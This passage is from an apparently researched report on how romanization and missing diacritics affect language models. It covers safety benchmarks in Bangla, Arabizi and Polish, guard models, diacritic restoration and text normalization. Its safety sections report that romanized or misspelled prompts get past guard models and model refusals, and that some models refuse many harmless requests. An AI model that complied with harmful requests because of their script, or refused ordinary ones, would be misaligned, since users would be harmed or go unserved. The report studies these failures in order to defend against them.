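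The first four models complied more often with romanized requests, by 5.3 points on average. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied less often, by 14 and 18 points. They also stopped giving useful answers to most Offensive prompts, where a useful answer was the right response.

Command A+'s share of suitable replies to harmful requests fell from about 81% to 69% when the requests were romanized, whereas a model that had simply become more cautious would have refused more of them. It complied with only 17.8% of the romanized requests, so at least 13% of its replies neither complied nor dealt with the request suitably. For TigerLLM, this share was at least 10%. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the two models failed to understand the romanized prompts. A model that understood these prompts better might comply with more of them, unless its safety training also covered romanized text.

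The compliance figures are less reliable than those for suitable replies. The two judges agreed on whether a reply was suitable in 81.9% of cases but on whether it complied in only 48.2%. They disagreed about compliance mainly because they treated partial answers and safe alternatives differently. In Bangla script, at least 13% of Command A+'s replies to harmful requests counted as both compliant and suitable. Replies that gave substantial or directly usable help were less common, at 5% to 22% depending on the model and written form.

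A simulated filter that blocked every prompt the model itself had labelled Harmful or Severe reduced compliance by only about 5 percentage points in each written form, to 29.1% for romanized prompts. The models had given most of the harmful prompts a lower label, so the filter let them through.

### Guard models and romanized text

Kabir and colleagues tested three existing guard models on the same prompts: Meta's Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard (which covers 17 languages) and IndicGuard (which covers ten Indian languages). The arrows go from Bangla script to romanized text. The last column shows how often, on average, the six language models still complied with harmful requests when the guard blocked every prompt it flagged.

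| Guard model | Unsafe prompts passed (%) | Safe prompts flagged (%) | Severe prompts caught (%) | Compliance with the guard in place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 → 51.8 | 1.0 → 19.8 | 63.5 → 63.1 | 27.5 → 19.3 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 → 60.4 | 2.3 → 5.6 | 83.8 → 55.5 | 19.6 → 22.5 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 → 62.9 | 10.6 → 4.7 | 83.6 → 48.5 | 16.5 → 22.6 |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was romanized. Romanization made Llama Guard 3 more likely to flag text but no better at recognizing harm. Compliance with romanized prompts was lowest with Llama Guard 3, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones, most of which are customer complaints about products, and its overall accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.1%.

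Guards can also block too much in the usual script. In Bangla script, PolyGuard and IndicGuard blocked over 60% of the Offensive prompts, which a model should answer.

The team then trained a guard of its own. It started from MuRIL, a language model for Indian languages with 237 million parameters, and trained separate versions on each written form and one version on all three. The table gives macro-F1 on the four levels:

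| Training text | Tested on romanized text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 39.4 | 87.2 | 76.3 |
| Code-mixed | 42.9 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| Romanized | 80.2 | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| All three | 84.4 | 87.8 | 88.3 |

The version trained only on Bangla script scored 39.4 on romanized text, less than half its score in the original script. MuRIL's developers had already trained it on text paired with transliterations, so general familiarity with romanization was evidently not enough for this task. Training only on romanized examples with safety labels gave a score of 80.2, which accounts for most of the gain. Combining all three forms added another 4.2 points and kept performance high in the other two. Each version was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

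The combined version also scored 43 to 46 points higher than the best language model in each written form. This comparison favours the guard, which was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, while the language models had to infer the boundaries between levels.

Most of the test's safe prompts are also easy. Of the 698, 576 are product complaints that a program built from fixed templates, and the training data contains many more like them. The guard classified all 576 correctly. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 of the other 122 (about 14%) in Bangla script and about 23 (about 19%) in romanized form. A service with many ordinary users would notice error rates that high.

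### Machine-made romanization

A translation model produced all the romanized prompts, and nobody checked them by hand. The prompts keep the original words in order, but the model may have got some of them wrong, and a single program spells more consistently than thousands of people do. *BanglaVeilGuard* uses a set of rules to romanize its prompts instead, and the two benchmarks sometimes spell the same word differently. "How" is *kibhabe* in an example from Kabir and colleagues and *kivabe* in one from Hassan and Hossain. The rules can also drop vowels that most people would type, giving *onugrh* for *onugroho*, part of the phrase for "please".

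It's hard to predict whether real messages would give better or worse results. People use more varied spellings and abbreviations, which should make their messages harder to classify. But models are trained on online text that contains popular spellings, so they may handle these better than spellings generated by a program. The triage test used messages that people had written, and models did worse on the romanized ones there too. A safety test of the same kind would need harmless and harmful requests typed by Bangla speakers in their own spelling.

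### Confusion mistaken for safety

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a "containment mirage", in which a model seems to avoid offensive language only because it has failed to process the text. The researchers gave five models 53 Bangla insults. In each prompt, a student says that someone called him the word and asks what it means. The researchers recorded whether the model explained the insult correctly and whether it repeated the word, counting repetition as a safety failure. They also tested English equivalents.

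| Written form | Explained correctly (%) | Repeated the word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 89.1 | 92.8 |
| Romanized Bangla | 83.8 | 95.5 |
| Bangla with spaces between characters | 76.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| English with spaces between characters | 87.5 | 45.3 |

Models repeated the insults much less often when the Bangla words contained extra spaces, which counts as an improvement in safety by the study's own measure. But the researchers read the replies and found confused explanations, nonsense and complaints about the format. They attribute this to tokenizers that could no longer join the characters into familiar tokens.

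Confusion accounts for some of the apparent safety in Bangla, but it can't account for most of it in English. For the spaced Bangla words, 83 of the 265 replies did not repeat the insult, but only 63 failed to explain it, so at least 20 replies explained the word without repeating it. In English, 145 replies left the word out, although only 33 failed to explain it. One possible explanation is that models avoid writing out a word they receive in pieces.

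Romanization didn't produce the same effect. On average, models understood the romanized insults slightly less well and repeated them slightly more often. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b understood them better. It correctly explained 79.2% of the 53 insults in Bangla script and 96.2% in Latin letters, a difference of nine answers. The other four models together fell from 91.5% to 80.7%. Habib and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b learned more from Bangla in Latin letters.

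Repeating the word may not be a failure, since someone who asks what an insult means has a legitimate reason to want an explanation, and a word is hard to explain without mentioning it. The study is therefore better evidence about what models understand than about whether they cause harm.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, found a similar problem in ten African languages, including Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. They call it "incidental non-assistance": a model gives no harmful help because its reply is broken, incomplete or beside the point. A program that only checks whether harmful help is absent would count such a reply as safe. To avoid this, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score the safety and the language quality of each reply separately, on a scale of 0 to 100:

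| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The strongest model was almost as safe in the African languages as in English, while Llama 3.1 8B could hardly write a usable reply. Refusal rates alone would not distinguish the strongest model's sensible refusals from Llama's garbled answers. The comparison is between languages, so it doesn't show what happens when the spelling of one language changes.

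*IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark for 12 South Asian languages, found that romanized and mixed text was less effective at eliciting harmful output when models had to answer in a fixed format. This appears to contradict the Bangla findings, but confusion may also help explain it. Harmful output could fall because safeguards work better, because models understand the text less well, or both. In the tests by Kabir and colleagues, the two models whose compliance fell also could no longer answer Offensive prompts.

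### Refusing harmless requests

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested whether models still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the prompts are in Arabizi (everyday romanized Arabic). They used 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts, which GPT-4o-mini converted from standard Arabic. Of the harmless prompts, 270 concern sensitive subjects, so they resemble harmful requests on the surface. The arrows in the table go from standard Arabic to Arabizi. The last column is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, which would be 0 for a model that refused both equally often.

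| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 94.8 → 70.0 | 10.8 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 25.0 |
| Fanar-9B | 93.3 → 43.8 | 5.8 → 3.3 | 87.5 → 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3 → 83.8 | 16.0 → 49.6 | 78.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.2 → 22.9 | 6.0 → 14.6 | 80.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 → 30.0 | 4.0 → 8.3 | 84.6 → 21.7 |

The models failed in different ways. Fanar and the two Qwen models stopped refusing most harmful prompts. Llama-3 still refused 84% of harmful prompts, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. In all five models, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts fell by at least 44 percentage points.

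A guard model, Qwen3Guard, decided whether each reply was a refusal. It agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time for standard Arabic but only 77.5% of the time for Arabizi. Small differences between the Arabizi scores therefore mean little, but these errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 86% to 23%. Annotators rated 22 of 30 sampled Arabizi prompts natural or mostly natural, six understandable but unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning.

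A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without giving harmful help. Of 44 audited replies that did not refuse properly, 25 gave harmful help, nine mixed a refusal with some help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four suggested a safe alternative. Ten of the 44 were replies to Arabizi prompts, too few to show whether confusion was more common with those prompts.

Zbib and colleagues also gave the five models further safety training on harmful requests machine-translated into standard Arabic. All five then refused about 90% or more of the harmful prompts in a separate standard Arabic set. In Arabizi, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by 5 to 13 points but stayed below 90% for every model and below 55% for three of them. Llama-3 also refused 57% of harmless Arabizi prompts, up from 50%. Safety training in one script carried over only partly to the other, as it did for the Bangla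 guard trained on a single written form.

Hassan and Hossain trained their Bangla guard on six kinds of text: standard, romanized, romanized with English words, code-mixed, misspelled and dialectal. It recognized 88.5% of the unsafe prompts in the test, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard and 41.7% for an NVIDIA guard, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless ones. In use, it blocked even more harmless prompts, because it blocked any prompt it was uncertain about. With the guard in front of TigerLLM-1B, 39% of harmless prompts were refused.

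The guarded system refused harmless prompts no more often in romanized Bangla (8 of 30) than in standard Bangla (10 of 30), but it refused more of those that were misspelled (13 of 30) or in dialect (17 of 28). The romanized, standard and misspelled prompts contain the same requests, so the extra refusals of misspelled text must come from the spelling or from chance. The dialect prompts come from a different source, a collection of hate speech, and their content may explain some of the refusals.

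The paper's figures for harmful replies are less useful. A program identified refusals by searching for certain phrases, and it counted 94% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies to unsafe prompts as failures. The researchers had cut those replies off at 128 tokens, which they acknowledge may have removed the phrases.

### Missing tone and vowel marks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns romanization or differences between languages. It covers romanized Bangla in some detail, Arabizi in one test, and other South Asian languages in one benchmark. None of these tests isolates how dropping tone or vowel marks affects whether a model refuses a harmful request.

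The nearest test is in Polish. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, compared guard models on 900 texts, mostly replies from language models, before and after a program altered them. It made between 1 and 20 changes to each text, including altered diacritics, typing errors and the kinds of mistakes that scanning software makes. The score is macro-F1 for telling safe from unsafe text, from 0 to 1:

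| Model | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the Polish benchmark data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

HerBERT, a small Polish model, lost very little, while GPT-4.1's score fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the benchmark mixed missing diacritics with other spelling errors, so it is unclear how much of the damage the missing diacritics caused. In one printed example, *działań* ("actions") became *dzialan*, while other words in the same sentence had swapped or missing letters. A version of the benchmark with only the diacritics removed would separate the two effects.

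Safety tests in the languages where diacritics matter most have not compared text with and without them. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports guard-model results for Vietnam and six other Southeast Asian countries. *SalamahBench* (2026) compares safety across varieties of Arabic. Zbib and colleagues list the effect of Arabic diacritics on refusal as future work.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models can internally represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. In six languages with little training data, including Yorùbá, models refused an average of 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.9% of harmless ones. Without Yorùbá, the average for harmless prompts falls to 6.5%. If the averages give each language equal weight, models refused about 27% of harmless prompts in Yorùbá. Unfamiliar diacritics may contribute to this, but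 so may poor translations and a general lack of Yorùbá training data. Running the same prompts with and without diacritics would show whether spelling affects refusals.

Classification results give some reason to expect that written form affects safety behaviour. As described earlier, JEV recognized Vietnamese hate speech less well without diacritics, and models scored lower on AraTrust, the Arabic trustworthiness benchmark, with added vowel marks. Neither test measured refusals. The models in the Bangla test replied suitably to many prompts they had mislabelled, so a model that misclassifies a comment may still refuse a harmful request in the same spelling.

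Missing diacritics could also cause an error that more safety training wouldn't fix. Without them, the Vietnamese sentences for "I want to sell a table" and "I want to shoot you" are both written *toi muon ban ban*. A guard model would block people selling furniture if it flagged every such sentence and miss real threats if it allowed them all, so it would need the rest of the conversation to tell which meaning was intended.

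## Restoring missing marks automatically

A program called a restorer tries to add the missing marks to a sentence such as *Baba mi ni oko nla*, by guessing them from context, before a language model reads it. On the standard Yorùbá test, the best specialised restorers get about 85% of words right, and a wrong guess can be a real word with a different meaning.

### Measuring the mistakes

Gali and Muhammad score Yorùbá restorers with four error rates, among other measures. Each compares the output with a correctly marked reference sentence:

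- Word error rate (WER) is the smallest number of words to replace, add or delete to turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference.
- Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation for characters.
- Diacritic error rate (DER) is the share of marked letters in the reference that have the wrong marks in the output.
- Word diacritic error rate (WDER) is the share of marked words in the reference that the output doesn't reproduce exactly.

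The reference sentence is *Bàbá mi ní ọkọ̀ ńlá*, "My father has a big car". Four of its five words have marks, on seven letters in total. In NFC it is 19 characters long, including spaces.

| Output | Mistake | WER | CER | DER | WDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bàbá mi ní ọkọ ńlá | accent missing, so "husband" replaces "car" | 1/5 = 20% | 1/19 = 5% | 1/7 = 14% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Bàbá mí ní ọkọ̀ ńlá | accent added to *mi*, "my" | 1/5 = 20% | 1/19 = 5% | 0% | 0% |
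| Bàbá ní ọkọ̀ ńlá | *mi* missing | 1/5 = 20% | 3/19 = 16% | 0% | 0% |

The diacritic error rate (DER) detects only the mistake in *ọkọ̀*, because *mi* has no marks in the reference. A restorer that drops or replaces words can therefore still have a fairly low DER. One older public model, omowe-T5 menyo, has a DER of 20% but a word error rate of 44%.

Scoring against a single reference can also be too strict. *Bàbá mi ní oko ńlá*, "My father has a big farm", would count as a mistake here, although the unmarked sentence could be read that way. *Advancing Arabic Diacritization* (Mohamed and Mubarak, 2025) introduced a test for Arabic that accepts several correct versions.

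Even a small word error rate leaves mistakes in many sentences. If a restorer gets each word wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a sentence of *n* words is entirely correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 20-word sentence, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, at a word error rate of 5%, and about 4% at a rate of 15%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so more sentences are entirely correct than the formula predicts.

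### How restorers work

Character tagging treats each letter as a classification problem. MenakBERT, from Cohen and colleagues, and the system described in *D-Nikud* (Rosenthal and Shaked, 2023) both work this way for Hebrew. The model reads all the letters in context and makes up to three choices for each: its vowel mark, whether it has a dot inside, and, for the letter ש, whether it stands for *sh* or *s*. The program then attaches the chosen marks to the original letters, so it can't drop or change a letter.

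A tagger can also add information that the standard marks don't show. Kolani and colleagues trained an existing Hebrew tagger with about 300 million parameters to add three extra signs, including one that marks stress when it falls before the last syllable. With that sign, a reader can tell *bira* "beer" from *bira* "capital city".

A sequence-to-sequence model rewrites the whole sentence, as a translation system would. *YAD* (Olawole, Alabi and colleagues, 2024) does this with T5, a type of model that turns one text into another. Such a model can also correct other mistakes, but nothing forces it to keep the original words. The researchers removed all the marks from 60% of their training examples and only the tone marks from another 20%. In the rest, they removed the tone marks and either deleted a word or swapped two words, so the model also had to learn to insert and move words.

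Yo-ByT5, Gali and Muhammad's restorer, is also a sequence-to-sequence model, but it reads and writes single bytes. To turn *oko* into *ọkọ̀*, it copies the *k* and writes new bytes for the two vowels. It has about 300 million parameters. The multilingual T5 model mT5-base has 582 million, about two thirds of which handle its vocabulary of word pieces.

The simplest method is to ask a general language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) started with the bare instruction "Restore the diacritics" and gave more detailed instructions after Meta's Llama 2 7B did badly. According to Gali and Muhammad, several models in that study scored below a program that returns its input unchanged.

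Gorman and Pinter suspect that general models are weak at restoring marks because cleaning software removed the marks from their training data. A small check by Cohen and colleagues fits this explanation. Before training their Hebrew model for the task, they gave it sentences with placeholders where the marks belonged. The model mostly produced no marks when all of them were hidden, but when only a few words had hidden marks, it usually got the simple, common words right.

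### Results for Yorùbá

The YAD test set has 3,330 sentences from Adelani and colleagues' translation collection. Olawole and colleagues trained Yorùbá T5 models in four sizes. The BLEU score rose from 36.3 with 14 million parameters to 70.2 with 280 million. A model for African languages with three times that many parameters scored 66.8.

The kind of training text also mattered. On input with no marks, the largest model scored 57.2 after training on 27,739 Bible sentences but 72.0 after training on 13,467 sentences from the same collection as the test. Training on both sets plus the Jehovah's Witnesses texts raised the score to 78.7. This last version did no better when the input kept its underdots, scoring 78.4, which suggests that tone marks are harder to restore. Gali and Muhammad likewise found that all seven restorers they tested made more errors in tone marks alone than in underdots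 alone.

The table shows four of those seven. The last column is the share of errors in which the model replaced, dropped or added a word, rather than just putting the wrong marks on one.

| Model | Parameters | DER (%) | WER (%) | CER (%) | Errors that changed the words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | 300 million | 10.1 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| mT5-base | 582 million | 10.3 | 14.5 | 4.4 | 26.4 |
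| gpt-oss:120b | about 120 billion | 28.4 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 22.9 |
| ByT5-small menyo | 300 million | 40.9 | 45.0 | 30.8 | 59.8 |

Yo-ByT5 and mT5-base are about equally accurate, and the difference in DER is within the margin of error. But multiplying WER by the last column suggests that mT5-base changes roughly one word in 26, compared with one in 800 for Yo-ByT5. Readers may find a replaced word harder to notice than a missing accent if the sentence still makes sense.

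Models that read bytes aren't always this reliable. ByT5-small menyo has the same design and size as Yo-ByT5, yet most of its errors changed the words, so the difference must come from training. Because 78% of Yo-ByT5's training sentences come from the Bible, it may do worse on slang, contractions and loanwords, which the test doesn't measure separately.

Given one example in its prompt, the general model gpt-oss:120b kept all the original words in 53.4% of sentences under 60 characters but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more. The model may be no more likely to change a word in a long sentence than in a short one. It changes an estimated 8% of words, and at a constant rate of 8.4% per word, it would keep every word in about half of eight-word sentences but in under 2% of 48-word sentences.

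Ayoola and Olukanmi (2026), in *Automatic Diacritization Models for a High-Population Low-Resource African Language (Yorùbá)*, tested stronger general models on the same sentences, with all marks removed. The specialised mT5-base restorer had a word error rate of 18.3%, compared with 19.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini was slightly ahead on the character-based ChrF score, 84.7 to 84.4. Ayoola and Olukanmi conclude that training on Yorùbá data remains important. The GPT-5.2 result supports this convincingly, but Gemini's word error rate was within one point of the specialised model's, which is also evidence that the advantage of specialised models is disappearing.

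The error rates in these two papers aren't comparable, even though both use YAD. The same mT5-base restorer has a DER of 10.3% in one and 43.4% in the other, but similar BLEU scores of 70.5 and 68.7. Ayoola and Olukanmi also report a character error rate of 34.9%, almost twice the restorer's word error rate. With ordinary edit distance, the 18% of words that are wrong would have to contain over a third of all characters. This may be because their program compares characters by position, so that one missing letter makes the rest of the sentence count as wrong. Gali and Muhammad match up the words before they check the marks.

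General models did better in a broader comparison, *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* (Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki, 2026), which tested 12 of them against four specialised restorers on MultiDiac, a new set of Arabic and Yorùbá texts with varied kinds of ambiguity. Many general models beat the specialised restorers in both languages, but the smaller general models invented or altered text. Further training on a small amount of Yorùbá made four small open models more accurate and reduced the invented text. The specialised restorers may have done worse on MultiDiac than on YAD because MultiDiac's texts differ more from their training data, but different scoring and models could also explain the contrast.

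### Hebrew and the less common reading

On a widely used Hebrew test set, Rosenthal and Shaked found that a program from the Israeli organization Dicta marked 94.1% of words correctly. Their own system, D-Nikud, scored 90.8%, and an earlier system, Nakdimon, scored 89.8%. Dicta's program combines a neural network with tables of rules that experts wrote. Small differences on this test mean little, because Melichov and colleagues report frequent errors in the test set's reference marks.

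The ranking changed on texts that use feminine forms. D-Nikud marked 88.5% of words correctly, Nakdimon 84.9% and Dicta's program 67.3%. Unmarked שלך, "yours", is *shelkha* when addressed to a man and *shelakh* when addressed to a woman. A restorer that usually chooses the masculine form will do well on most Hebrew text but badly on this collection. Nearly all of the Dicta program's mistakes there changed the pronunciation. D-Nikud may have had an advantage because its training data included a group of texts labelled "male_female".

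Training text can also bias a restorer towards a rare word. When Cohen and colleagues added the Bible to their training data, MenakBERT gave the word for "whole" in a sentence about a platoon under fire the marks for "Solomon", which has the same letters. The right choice was obvious to a person from the surrounding words.

Recordings can make up for a shortage of marked text. Melichov and colleagues started with a model that had learned Hebrew pronunciation from audio, then trained it to add vowel marks. They tested it on 100 hand-corrected sentences. After training on 1,000 marked sentences, its word error rate was 23.6%, compared with 37.4% for a model without the audio training. With 10,000 marked sentences, the rates were closer, at 13.4% and 15.7%.

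### Tagalog homographs

Tagalog writers rarely use the marks that show stress and a final glottal stop, so *puno* can stand for *punò* ("tree") or *punô* ("full"). In *TDR*, De Leon, Fermin and colleagues (2026) marked 48,459 occurrences of 40 such words in news articles and tested whether models could choose the right form.

In one task, the model had to restore a whole sentence. The score is the share of sentences in which all the target words have the right marks:

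| Method | Sentences with all target words correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Always choose the more common form | 85.2 |
| Simple classifier for each word | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without further training | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training on TDR | 97.0 |
| SEA-LION-8B, without further training | 0.7 |
| SEA-LION-8B, after training on TDR | 97.0 |

A high score can be weak evidence that a program handles ambiguity well. In the top row, a program that never chooses the less common form still restores 85% of sentences correctly, because most sentences don't contain one.

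The near-zero scores understate what the untrained models can do. The prompt didn't list the 40 words, and a sentence counted only if the model also marked words such as *nása* ("at"), which people normally leave unmarked. In an easier task with four options, the untrained models did worse than always choosing the common form. But one option was the ordinary unmarked spelling, which a model that has mostly seen Tagalog without marks may favor. Both models are small, so these results don't show what a larger one could do.

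De Leon and colleagues then gave the text to a speech synthesizer. It mispronounced 35.7% of the target words when the text was unmarked, 12.4% when the trained Llama model had restored the marks, and 11.5% when people had marked the text. The listeners agreed only moderately about what they heard, but the improvement is large.

### Restoring text before a model reads it

Restoring marks commits a text to one reading, but a speech synthesizer has to choose one pronunciation anyway. A program that writes Yorùbá for readers who expect full marking also has to choose. Restoration can also help a model trained mainly on marked text, like Adebambo's name recognizer, by making unmarked input resemble the text it was trained on. A team can add a restorer without retraining the model that uses its output.

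The benefit of restoring marks is less clear for a model that already handles unmarked text. A restorer that sees only the unmarked sentence can't lower the ambiguity that entropy measures. It can apply what it learned in training, but a large general model may have learned just as much. The restorer may also have less context. If it processes one message at a time, it can't use an earlier message in which the writer mentioned planting maize.

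Suppose that writer means "My father has a big farm", but the restorer returns *Bàbá mi ní ọkọ̀ ńlá*, which means he has a big car. The sentence is spelled correctly, and nothing in it shows that a program added the marks. The model has no cue to check the meaning, so the writer may only discover the mistake when the answer discusses parking or insurance. With the unmarked sentence, the model could at least have detected that *oko* has several meanings. These errors are most likely in messages that often need the less common form, such as Hebrew messages addressed to women.

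Full marking can also make text less familiar, as the Arabic exam questions showed. Alqahtani, Aldarmaki and Diab (2019), in *Homograph Disambiguation Through Selective Diacritic Restoration*, tried marking only some Arabic words. They trained separate systems on each version of the text:

| Words with restored marks | Sentence similarity (correlation with human ratings) | Translation into English (BLEU) | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) |
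|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 27.1 | 97.99 |
| All | 0.593 | 26.8 | 98.06 |
| Those whose readings have different English translations | 0.616 | 27.3 | 97.94 |
| Those with more than one possible reading | 0.591 | 27.0 | 98.11 |

Marking every word helped slightly with grammar but hurt the two tasks that depend on meaning, probably because it divided each word's examples among several rarer spellings. Even this "all" version left out the grammatical endings, which the restorer got wrong much more often than other marks. The gains from selective marking are small, and which words are best to mark depends on the task. Selective marking also doesn't prevent silent mistakes, since it commits to one reading of the most ambiguous words.

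### Passing on several readings or asking the user

A restorer could instead keep the original sentence and add a note that *oko* may mean "farm" or, as *ọkọ̀*, "vehicle". The model could then use the whole conversation to decide. Listing every version of a sentence quickly becomes impractical. A sentence with both *igba*, which has four readings, and *oko*, which has the five in the earlier table, has 20 versions. Listing the readings word by word takes only nine entries, though the note still adds tokens and many of the readings will make no sense in context.

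A program must also decide which words need a note. *A Context-Contrastive Inference Approach To Partial Diacritization* (2024) describes an Arabic method from Esmail and colleagues (2022) that could be adapted for this. One network reads the whole sentence and another reads only the part up to the current word. Where their predictions differ, the program adds the first network's marks. Such differences could also trigger a note or a question, but this would miss words that are ambiguous even in the context of the whole sentence.

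Of these options, only asking the user can obtain information missing from the conversation. But it interrupts people, so it makes sense when two readings are likely and would lead to different answers. A translator of a legal document should ask more often than a program that sorts comments by topic. The question should offer the likely readings as choices. Alqahtani and colleagues cite an Arabic project in which annotators agreed about marks much more often when software suggested possible readings than when they decided themselves which marks to add.

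If a recording of the text exists, it may be possible to recover the missing marks from it without asking anyone. *Constrained CTC Decoding for Efficient Diacritic Restoration* (2026) makes an Arabic speech recognizer keep the letters of a known text and use the audio to choose only the marks. The speaker's vowels then distinguish words that look the same on the page.

None of these studies compares giving a single restored sentence with giving several readings or asking the user, so they don't test the argument that keeping the ambiguity visible is better. All three approaches would fail in some cases. De Leon and colleagues asked two Filipino linguistics professors when to write *kilalá* and when to write *kilála*, both forms of a word for "known", and got conflicting advice. The researchers had to make up a rule, using *kilála* if the sentence mentions who knows the person and *kilalá*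 otherwise.

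## Normalizing text and training on several written forms

A developer can remove existing diacritics instead of guessing missing ones, so that every word has a single unmarked spelling. Gorman and Pinter oppose this in most cases. They recommend leaving the marks in place and converting text to one Unicode normalization form, no matter which. A developer can also train the model on both the marked text and a stripped copy.

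### Fewer spellings and shorter token sequences

Stripping diacritics reduces the number of spellings a model has to learn and makes formal text resemble what many people type. Gorman and Pinter accept that stripping may be sensible for some applications when a corpus uses diacritics inconsistently. They reject inconsistent encoding as a reason to strip, because normalization fixes that without deleting anything.

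Stripping diacritics can also save tokens, but the number saved depends on the language. In a Spanish sentence from *Don Quixote*, it saved one token with each of the three tokenizers Gorman and Pinter tried. In a verse from the Quran, it cut multilingual BERT's count from 47 tokens to 12, but three of those 12 were the marker for an unknown word, so part of the saving came from losing three words.

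The tokenizer matters too. Rotaru, whose Neurograf project built Romanian models from scratch, compared lightly filtered web text with text in which every line contained all five Romanian letters with diacritics. For the same number of characters, Microsoft's Phi-2 tokenizer produced 27% more tokens on the text with diacritics, and Google's Gemma tokenizer produced 12% more. Neurograf's own tokenizer, trained on Romanian, produced 2% fewer. The samples contain different sentences, so diacritics may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tokenizer trained on text with diacritics seems to avoid most of the extra tokens.

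### GreekBERT does well without accents

In *GREEK-BERT*, Koutsikakis, Chalkidis and colleagues (2020) lowercased their training text and removed all accents "to provide the widest possible normalization". They compared the resulting model with multilingual models at labelling parts of speech, finding names, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Accents and capitals | Tokens per word | Parts of speech, accuracy (%) | Names, F1 | Inference, accuracy (%) |
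|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreekBERT | removed | 1.33 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 78.6 |
| XLM-R | kept | 1.92 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| Multilingual BERT, uncased | removed | 2.43 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 73.9 |
| Multilingual BERT, cased | kept | 2.65 | 98.1 | 82.1 | 73.5 |

GreekBERT matched or beat XLM-R even though it strips accents and XLM-R keeps them, so stripping clearly doesn't ruin a model. But GreekBERT also had the advantage of training only on Greek, and its vocabulary has 35,000 Greek tokens against XLM-R's 4,862. The two versions of multilingual BERT are a closer comparison. Their scores differ by at most 0.6 points, and neither version is consistently ahead.

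These tasks are also a weak test of accents. *Νόμος* ("law") and *νομός* ("county") are both nouns, so a program that labels parts of speech doesn't need to tell them apart. Koutsikakis and colleagues note that a Greek word's ending often reveals its part of speech. One of the confusions they describe comes from the missing capitals rather than the missing accents, since *καστρο* can be "castle" or Fidel Castro's surname, and both have the same accent.

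Gorman and Pinter, citing Yakubov's *How Do We Learn What We Cannot Say?* (2024), report that GreekBERT does poorly at morphological analysis, or identifying features such as a word's case and gender. They suggest that stripping diacritics is "perhaps" the cause. Testing this would require training a second GreekBERT in the same way on accented text.

A stronger objection to GreekBERT's design is that it removes accents that distinguish one word from another. The model handles only unaccented text, so a user who types *νόμος* (law) rather than *νομός* (county) gets no benefit from the accent, even in a sentence that could be about either.

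### BioMistral does better on unmarked Romanian

According to Gorman and Pinter, Ioana Buhnila found that BioMistral, a small medical language model, defined Romanian medical terms better when the terms were written without diacritics. Gorman and Pinter describe this as the more common everyday form. The finding supports the argument that a model does best on text that looks like its training data.

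However, BioMistral also tended to write the term in brackets, with its diacritics, before giving the definition. It had evidently learned to connect the two spellings, which would have been impossible if its developers had removed diacritics from all its training text. The result therefore supports removing diacritics from this model's input, but not from training data in general.

Even for BioMistral, the language of the instruction may matter more than diacritics. In a related test of 100 terms, Buhnila's *How Good are Multilingual Small Language Models at Explaining Medical Knowledge?* found that 70% of the Romanian answers were correct with an English prompt and 94% with a Romanian one. English made up 98.75% of the model's medical training text, so its behavior with Romanian may not generalize to a model trained on more Romanian text.

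Adding or removing diacritics throughout a text may not fix every error, because some models handle one word better with a mark and another better without it. Russian writers rarely mark stress. When Gorman and Pinter tested the translation system MarianNMT, it mistranslated *па́дают* ("they fall") as "grow" only when the stress was marked, but it mistranslated *опа́ли* ("they fell") only when the mark was missing.

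### What Neurograf measured

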